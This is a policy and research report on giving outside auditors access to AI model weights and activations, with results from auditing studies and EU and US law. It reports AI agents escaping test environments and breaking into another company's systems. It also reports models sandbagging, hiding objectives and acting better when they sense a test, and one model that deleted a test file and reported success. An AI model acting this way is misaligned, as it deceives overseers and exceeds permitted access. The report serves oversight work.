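# Securing auditors' access to AI model internals before interpretability methods mature

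## What does it mean to ask for access to a model's internals early?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI model, or of a developer's claims about it, by a person or body independent of that developer. Auditors include government evaluators, non-profits and private firms. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers want auditors to look inside the models too, and want the arrangements for this in place soon, although the methods for making sense of what is inside are still immature.

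A language model's internals include its weights and activations, both of which are numbers. Weights are set during training. A large model has billions of them, and anyone who copies them can run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards. Activations are the values the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of these values to the next. The weights stay the same from one request to another, while the activations change with every word.

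A gradient measures how much a chosen result, such as the probability of a forbidden answer, would shift in response to a small change in each weight or each part of the input. Developers use gradients to train models. Auditors can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail, which usually works better than guessing. Interpretability methods explain or predict a model's behaviour from its weights and activations, but nobody can yet use them to certify a model as safe.

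### Five kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts the access an auditor might have into five kinds. Each of the first four includes everything in the rows above it.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | A task that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Writing prompts by hand to draw out harmful answers |
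| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Steering the search for harmful prompts by small shifts in those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of weights, activations and gradients, plus further training, but no copy of the weights | Training the model on a few new examples to see whether a suppressed ability returns |
| White-box | The weights themselves | Copying the weights |
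| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or the decision that caused it |

White-box and de facto white-box access differ only in whether auditors can copy the weights. A developer can therefore allow every analysis that auditors want while keeping the weights on its own servers. OpenAI offered a limited form of this access years ago with GPT-3.5, which customers could train further through an online service without seeing the weights.

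Outside-the-box access, which covers things like training data, code and the developer's own test results, is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. An auditor who has all of a model's weights may still not know what data the developer used or which faults its testers found. Training the model further also takes code and settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months getting right, and an auditor without them has to start over.

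Casper and colleagues give an example of what access to activations could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can look for pandering in sample conversations, but finding none is weak evidence about conversations that weren't tested. With activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative from the model's internal values alone. If no classifier can do this, the model probably does not represent the difference, which is better evidence that the difference will not affect its answers.

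A request for access to a model's internals is early when its purpose is to determine from the model's activations what knowledge it contains or whether it is deceiving its testers. Asking for the access needed for gradient-guided attacks and further training is not premature, because these methods already find faults.

### A right, a place and people

To use any of these kinds of access, an auditor needs a right to look, a secure place to look, and people who can understand what they see. An auditor can have any one of these without the others.

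A developer cannot narrow or withdraw a right when it becomes inconvenient. The access that auditors of the leading models have in late 2026 is closer to permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would work inside the company. The companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of the four groups must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet.

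European rules come closer to establishing a right of access. The code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but it leaves open whether that ever includes access to activations.

The secure place can be a room at the developer's site, or a remote system that runs the auditor's analysis and returns the results without releasing the weights. As for people, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, concedes that developers know their own training runs better than outsiders feasibly can. But it argues for involving outsiders because detecting a scheming model (one that covertly works against its developers) takes different skills from building one, and an independent group can pool those skills and spread the work over several companies.

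In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, which three researchers carried out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the people and a place to work but very few rights, and more skill or better facilities would not have lifted the limits on them. They could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

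### The argument for asking now

The case for early access runs as follows.

1. White-box methods will probably become important to claims that a model is safe.
2. Legal rights, secure facilities and trained staff each take a long time to put in place.
3. Rules about access become harder to change once they have settled.
4. The cost of holding access before it is fully useful is bearable.

Therefore outsiders should press for access now, before the methods are ready.

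Suppose, for illustration, that interpretability becomes reliable in three years and the slowest of the three components takes five. If work on that component starts today, auditors will have to wait two years to use the reliable methods, compared with five if work starts only once the methods are reliable.

This chain of premises is a reconstruction from several works, and people who accept one premise do not necessarily accept the others.

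The fullest defence of the premise about importance is Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute for research on AI auditing. Its argument depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Auditors can sometimes catch this awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but it does not always appear there. Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model found unspoken signs of awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo concludes that evaluators should get activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. Apollo would be among the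 evaluators given this access, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

The same text says little about lead times. It states that deeper access "requires deliberate infrastructure to be established today", but leaves the technical details to researchers and doesn't estimate how long the work would take. Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels by how much confidence each can support, and judge the two highest not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. They want companies to run early pilots so that auditors can apply those levels "when needed". Their proposal covers whole companies, including governance records and staff interviews, and model internals are one item among several. It supports building audit capacity ahead of need, but says less about interpretability in particular.

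The premise that access rules harden comes from Casper and colleagues, who warn that norms often become "sticky" once regulators adopt them. They reported that, as of January 2024, every known external audit of a leading model had been black-box, and they feared that this would become the standard. They had some evidence that industry would like it to. While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. But if the premise holds, a badly drafted early right of access will also be hard to change.

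Casper and colleagues argue that remote access, on-site rooms and confidentiality law can bring the risk of leaks down to about the level of existing practice. They add that employees may be the greater danger, since rival developers regularly recruit them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already open sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. These arguments address only leaks. The case for asking early must also account for salaries and secure rooms during the years when the tools find little, and for whatever else auditors could have won with the same political effort.

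The paper by Casper and colleagues comes closest of these works to the whole argument. It contains part of each premise but doesn't combine them into a case for acting before the methods mature. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Apollo Research's summary of that paper, states the idea most briefly. Apollo Research argues that the most dangerous systems will likely require white-box evaluation and that outsiders will have a vital part in it, so it is important "to build and refine these pipelines early on", which implies that the pipelines take time to develop.

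### The case for waiting

The opposing view is that auditors should wait until methods are proven before asking for access. Researchers would first show that a technique answers a safety question, and auditors would then ask for exactly the access it needs.

The closest published position to the case for waiting is in Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), though they do not argue for waiting themselves. They hold that auditors should always have black-box access, because it yields direct evidence about the system people will use, exposes few secrets and works across model designs. Whether auditors need further access depends on the question they are asking. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test in which the auditor states a claim to be refuted, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and sets tolerable rates of false alarms and misses.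 The evidence required is then a technical matter. They accept that black-box audits have blind spots, but under their framework it is hard to justify a demand for activations without naming the test that the activations are for.

Experiments support being this specific about access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to stand in for auditors, then varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how unequally simple classifiers treated two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. The third task was to spot lies told by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Only the first hidden layer of access was crucial for this task. On kinds of lie absent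 from the stand-in auditor's training, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help. A law that simply required "full white-box access" would therefore have included a good deal of access that these audits could not use.

Some of the results favour asking early. Access made the most difference for manipulation and lying, which are also what worries safety auditors most. The stand-in auditors were small, so their scores are a lower bound on what better methods could achieve with the same access.

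Early access also creates exposure from the day the first auditor logs in, while the benefit comes only when the methods work, if they ever do. European privacy law already requires regulators' handling of personal data to be necessary and proportionate, and a request for access would struggle under any similar rule if the auditors could not explain what the access was for. Casper and colleagues, writing about black-box audits, warn that poor audits can raise public trust without good reason. An official inspection of activations would do the same damage if its tools missed deception, and it would carry more authority. While auditors wait for access, researchers can develop their tools on models whose weights are public.

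The problem with requiring proof that interpretability methods work before granting access is that much of the proof will come from the developers, who are the parties under audit. Casper and colleagues agree that public models have helped, but argue that no trial of an auditing tool is as informative as its use on real systems, and that researchers outside the companies will struggle to improve their methods without access.

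Some proposals take a middle position between early access and waiting. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that white-box access might suit particular conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. Apollo Research asks for access parity, meaning that outsiders should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. A company's use of a method would then be enough proof that the method is useful. But parity doesn't help an auditor without a secure place to work or trained staff. Waiting would be less burdensome if these could be arranged within months of a method being shown to work, but if they take years, auditors who wait will have to do without the method for that long.

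## What can auditors do with model internals today?

How premature a request for access would be depends on how well interpretability methods work today. Researchers usually test this by training a model to have a hidden flaw, giving it to auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and counting how often the auditors find it. Researchers call this test an auditing game, and they call the deliberately flawed model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

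In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game whose result seems to favour access to internals. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and then to conceal this. Three of the four teams of auditors uncovered the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues point out that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and its training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts through an online interface.

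The result doesn't show how much access to the weights and access to the training data each contributed. A team could identify the objective from signs of it in the training data, without interpreting any activations. Four teams and one model are also too few to show how often auditors with access to internals would succeed.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. The first team trained five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed as well as they could but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.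 They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. Probes are small classifiers that predict something about a model from its activations, in this case whether it is being deceptive.

The auditors correctly classified one of the five models. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. They relied mostly on transcripts and prompting, where the harmless oddities looked suspicious. The probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks. But the oddities also set off the probes, and the auditors had trouble knowing when to trust the readings.

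In a second round, with 80 more person-hours and the ability to train the models further, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's capabilities. It requires de facto white-box access but no interpretation of activations. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag on their own.

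### When black-box methods win

White-box methods did worse than other methods in the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some flattered every user, and others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one further tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every pairing of model and tool 16 times.

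The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One has the model continue a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format, another has it write the user's next message, and the third supplies the opening words of its answer. For each tool, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the three tools did no better than chat.

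The white-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models with the stronger training against confession, the white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which added a pattern to the model's activations to steer it toward honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

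An agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool finds it. Several of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a list of recognisable features, flagged a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this but asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow this gap, so part of the poor results may be due to Haiku rather than the activations.

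The winning tools depend on control over the raw text that enters the model. An ordinary chat window does not offer this control, so these results don't mean that one is enough for an audit. On this evidence, an auditor who negotiated for activations but not for this control would have secured the less useful kind of access.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Models that acquire a flaw through narrow training may be easier to read than models whose flaws arise by themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for surprising responses, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The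 investigator traced the error to the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When it changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

The researchers then gave a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in plain English. All three kinds of tool had helped auditors in earlier games with planted flaws. This time, none of them improved the agent's predictions on either of the two models studied. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and when another AI model spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

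Karvonen and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that a planted flaw often shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. This strategy works on the models from the 2025 hidden-objective game. The cause of an ordinary error is in the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which of many relevant concepts produced it. The tools described both the cause and the behaviour in almost every case but rarely connected them. One of the tools that write in English stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

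This was a narrow test. The agents could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test also covered only causes that can be found by editing the prompt, which an auditor with black-box access could do. Activations could still be useful where no such edit exists, but the result is discouraging for those cases, because nobody can check the tool's answer in them.

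### Does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is one of those cases, and the main reason advocates give for wanting activations. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether it affects behaviour by editing the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before acting. Removing reasoning in which the model speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that the model concealed, from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Together, these results are good evidence that awareness of testing caused some of the good behaviour.

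The experiment required permission to read the model's reasoning, rewrite it and have the model continue from the altered version. An AI company's ordinary customers can't do this. But the experiment doesn't require weights, activations or any interpretability method, and a developer could offer auditors the access it does require through a remote service.

Editing the written reasoning only works when the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. To look for unspoken suspicion in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an "activation verbaliser", a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in English. It applied the tool just before the model responded in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, after removing conversations that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the model's turns in the remaining conversations, 83.0% showed no sign of evaluation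 awareness and 7.6% did. Unspoken awareness, which auditors who read only the model's words would have missed, appeared in 6.5% of turns, and spoken awareness in 0.8%.

The other 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify, and counting them all as aware would more than double the rate. As a check, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions. The verbaliser indicated awareness in only seven, so it does not report awareness indiscriminately. But coding sessions are much calmer than the simulated crises, and Anthropic accepts that false readings may be more common when the stakes are high. The company also built a probe for evaluation awareness, and its readings agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's.

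In one training episode, Anthropic told the model to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. The model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned it at about a tenth of the words. A sparse autoencoder showed no sign that the model was thinking about a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser and suspects that the autoencoder was too small. Anthropic may well be right, but an outside auditor with the same two readings would have no independent way to tell which was correct.

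Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected behaviour. In an early version of the model, it suppressed activation patterns associated with being tested. Misbehaviour rose moderately, so awareness of testing had made the model look somewhat better than it was. Most of the increase came from helping people with harmful requests, and the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without it.

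Detecting a model's unspoken awareness that it is being evaluated requires access to its activations and a verbaliser trained to interpret them. Suppressing that awareness requires changing the activations while the model runs. Apollo Research proposes that developers let outsiders query a version of the model with the suppression already applied. Auditors could then use the method without seeing any activations, although they would have to trust that the developer had suppressed the right thing. Auditors still need these methods for newer models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes evaluation awareness as still significant and not always verbalised.

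### Access, data and computing power

None of these experiments shows how much access an auditor needs, or whether something else could replace it. Goyal and colleagues measured how far queries and computing power can replace access on three audit tasks. They used probes as stand-ins for auditors, treated a larger probe as more computing power, and ran each combination of resources 64 times.

Two of the three tasks were scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

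| Audit task | Models audited | What more access added |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how unequally a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Catch a developer who swaps one response for another | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Spot lies | Four open-weight language models | Raised AUROC by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less for each further layer |

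In the fairness task, the auditor estimates the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The predictions contain all the information needed, so the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, several times as much as access did.

In the manipulation task, the swapped response comes from a similar input that gets the opposite answer. An auditor who sees only the final yes or no can't detect the swap, because either answer would be plausible, and no amount of data or computing power lifted that auditor's score above chance. Seeing how confident the model was added 0.08 to the score, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because early layers still carry details of the input that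 later layers have discarded. A developer could try to fake the activations too, but would have to fake many layers consistently.

The lie-detection experiments used models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each lie in the training data was a wrong answer from a model that had been instructed to deceive and that otherwise answered the question correctly. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. With 3,000 examples and no access to hidden layers, AUROC was 0.90. With only 100 examples and access to the layer nearest the output, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and that layer, it was 0.98. Detection kept improving with access to deeper layers only on the Mistral model. The AUROC gain from full access ranged from 0.08 on Google's model to 0.21 on Mistral's.

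These scores fell sharply on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on models that denied knowing an answer, changed their answers when a harmful request put them under pressure, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the answers changed under pressure, two of the probes did no better than chance. Adding training examples usually made the results on new lies slightly worse. The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie.

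These figures are not enough to establish exact access requirements. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers. The language models were real products, but none was a frontier model, and the researchers tested only one audit question on them. The probes also learned from examples the researchers had already labelled as lies or honest answers. An auditor examining a new model for deception would not have such labels for the lies that matter most.

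### What a mature method would be

In discussing early access, we call a method mature if its error rates are known, it has found planted faults in blind tests, and its results hold on models other than those used to develop it.

Error rates include false alarms as well as misses, so a detection rate is not enough by itself. Suppose that ten models in a thousand are deceptive, and a method catches nine of them but also flags one honest model in ten. It will flag nine deceptive models and 99 honest ones, so a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of being deceptive. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor with only query access to 32 medical prediction models found planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the problems it reported were not confirmed when checked against the model.

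No one has yet tested methods for detecting deception on enough models to measure their error rates. To be 95% confident that a method misses fewer than one fault in twenty, researchers would need to see it catch about 59 in a row. The two sandbagging games had four sandbagging models in total, which Taylor and colleagues say is too few to estimate detection rates. *AuditBench* has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours and one base model, so they are far from 56 independent tests.

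Auditors need planted faults for validation because they provide a known right answer, but the way researchers plant them affects the result. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule. The training had lowered the models' scores for general conversation to 85.7% of the original model's and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original's. In a second collection, of 19 models, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts activations from the middle of a model into predicted words. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool can therefore look worse than it is because the test model is damaged, or better than it is because careless training leaves obvious traces in the activations. Wang and colleagues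 recommend blending the altered model's weights with the original's, which keeps the planted behaviour while undoing some of the damage.

Current methods most clearly fail the third condition. Lie detectors lost most of their accuracy on new kinds of lies, white-box tools stopped helping once models were better trained not to confess, and tools that had worked on planted quirks did not help with ordinary errors. Further training on correct answers has the best record of these methods, but its successes come from a few password-locked models.

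A method is mature in this sense only for a particular question. A probe could become reliable for detecting sandbagging on multiple-choice tests while researchers still can't tell whether a model has long-term goals of its own. Researchers can work on the first two conditions with public models, but to check whether results hold on the leading companies' models, they need the companies' permission or a legal right to access.

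## How long does a legal right of access take to win?

The European Union's legal right of access to AI models under the AI Act took 5.3 years to go from proposal to usable power. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, put forward the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments approved it in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as a grace period in which companies could work with regulators.

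This figure overstates the wait for access to general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for them. It would, however, have let national authorities ask for the source code of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers added general-purpose models during the negotiations and settled the main terms in December 2023. Counted from then, the wait was about 2.6 years. The longer figure is probably the better guide for a country starting with no AI law, and the shorter one for a country already negotiating a bill.

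### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, normally starts with documents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, Article 91 of the Act lets it demand a company's documentation and any further information needed to show compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

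For these evaluations, the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows access through online interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights. Source code, the program that trains or runs a model, does not contain the weights, so a company could have argued that the Act did not cover them.

The European Commission closed most of that gap with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for using Article 92. Access may now include weights, source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Evaluators may also be allowed to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. This seems to cover reading and altering activations, for example to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested,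 although the regulation never uses the word "activations". The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so it cannot watch what the evaluators try.

The company must provide all this by a deadline and may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. If it refuses, it risks a fine. On paper, this is at least de facto white-box access, and much more than any company is known to have voluntarily given an outside auditor.

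The Commission can request only access that is appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, and it must state its purpose and reasons. A company could therefore object to a request for activations if the method that needed them was unproven.

The other limit is that the right belongs to the Commission. An outside auditor benefits only if the Commission appoints it, usually after an open call. The Commission must consider any contracts the auditor has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an auditor, but the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models gained that experience by working with the companies. Apollo Research, for example, reports having worked with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests.

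### Has the Commission used the power?

The AI Office began to use its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and the use of independent evaluators. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

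The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, the companies may be unable to answer the Commission's questions fully, and direct evaluation would be more useful. She added that the first steps are always requests for information, though investigations can follow.

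In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. So the Commission had still not used its power to evaluate in the most prominent case available, four months after that power took effect and five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

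Winning a legal right of access may first require settling which models the Act covers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not demand access to a model before release, when an evaluation could do the most good.

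### The code of practice

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their riskiest models but gives little detail about how. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to fill in that detail. Companies can follow the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

The code treats a company's own evaluators differently from outsiders. Under Appendix 3.4, Apollo Research notes, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes activations, gradients and the model's written reasoning, as appropriate. Appendix 3.5 also requires companies to use independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another model that has already complied, or if the company cannot find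 a qualified evaluator. The second exemption means that a shortage of trained auditors excuses a company from the legal duty to use one.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the "appropriate" access the code promises outside evaluators can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" processes. It matches these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. On this reading, a company that lets evaluators only send prompts and read outputs and a company that gives them access to the model's activations could both be providing appropriate access.

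Earlier drafts were more demanding. Industry comments from February 2025 objected to a draft expectation that companies give evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with computing budgets and help from engineers. Two months later, industry asked the drafters to drop an emphasis on white-box and grey-box access. The final code kept the duty to use outside evaluators but described their access more vaguely. Lobbying may have weakened the access terms, but this sequence doesn't prove it, because the drafters were also cutting detail elsewhere. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), for example, removed all the key performance indicators.

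The drafting also ran late. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 and came out on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gave 2 May as the expected date for the final version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the release to 10 July, almost ten weeks later than expected. These delays are short compared with the years the Act took. The vagueness has lasted longer. In November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* lists what access such evaluators should have among the questions.

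### American laws are faster and give less

California passed its main AI safety law, SB 53, much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents. Developers must describe how they use any outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any, and the law gives evaluators no right of access to model internals.

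SB 53's history also shows that a legislature can pass a law quickly by leaving out the contested part, in this case outside audits. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them yearly from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

Even the reporting duty is narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger it. The law's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were in an evaluation when they escaped.

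Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too relies on safety plans and incident reports, and it gives auditors no right to examine weights or activations.

Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The audits start in 2028. A duty to undergo an audit is weaker than a right to see internals. Unless a law lists what the auditor may examine, the auditor and the company settle that in their contract, and the company usually pays the auditor.

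Two other California bills, both from February 2025, deal with who may audit. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill, as introduced, gave auditors a right of access to model internals.

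Goyal and colleagues report that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) will not help auditors unless Congress passes it, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Applies from | Years from proposal | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
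| EU AI Act, Article 92 | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 5.3 | Access for the Commission, which may include weights |
| The same, from the deal on general-purpose models | December 2023 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 2.6 | The same |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
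| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | 2028 | Up to 3 | Required audits |

The table covers only laws that passed, so it makes the process look faster and more certain than it is. American supporters of mandatory audits will have waited almost four years from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 by the time Illinois's audits begin. The sample is also tiny, and the only law in it that clearly covers model internals is the slowest.

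### Which steps can an early demand shorten?

The EU took about three years to draft and negotiate the whole AI Act, while California took under nine months for a narrow bill. Demanding access early helps most with legislation, because lawmakers can add a prepared clause to a bill they are already considering. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models this way, to a bill that originally addressed other concerns.

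Lobbying is harder to shorten. Companies start to resist when they learn of a demand, so asking sooner may only start the fight sooner. In the EU, the more detailed fight over access came after the Act had passed, during work on the code and the implementing rules. The code gave outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the draft procedural rules covered weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. All three remained in the final regulation. Supporters of access who stop paying attention once a law passes could miss the negotiations that determine what auditors can see.

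The Commission adopted the implementing rules for Article 92 on 20 July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The rules took effect on 10 August, eight days after the power they govern. Article 92 requires such rules but sets no deadline for them. A law could set one, and officials could write the rules while companies use their grace period to prepare, as happened here. Lawmakers also decide how long the grace period lasts.

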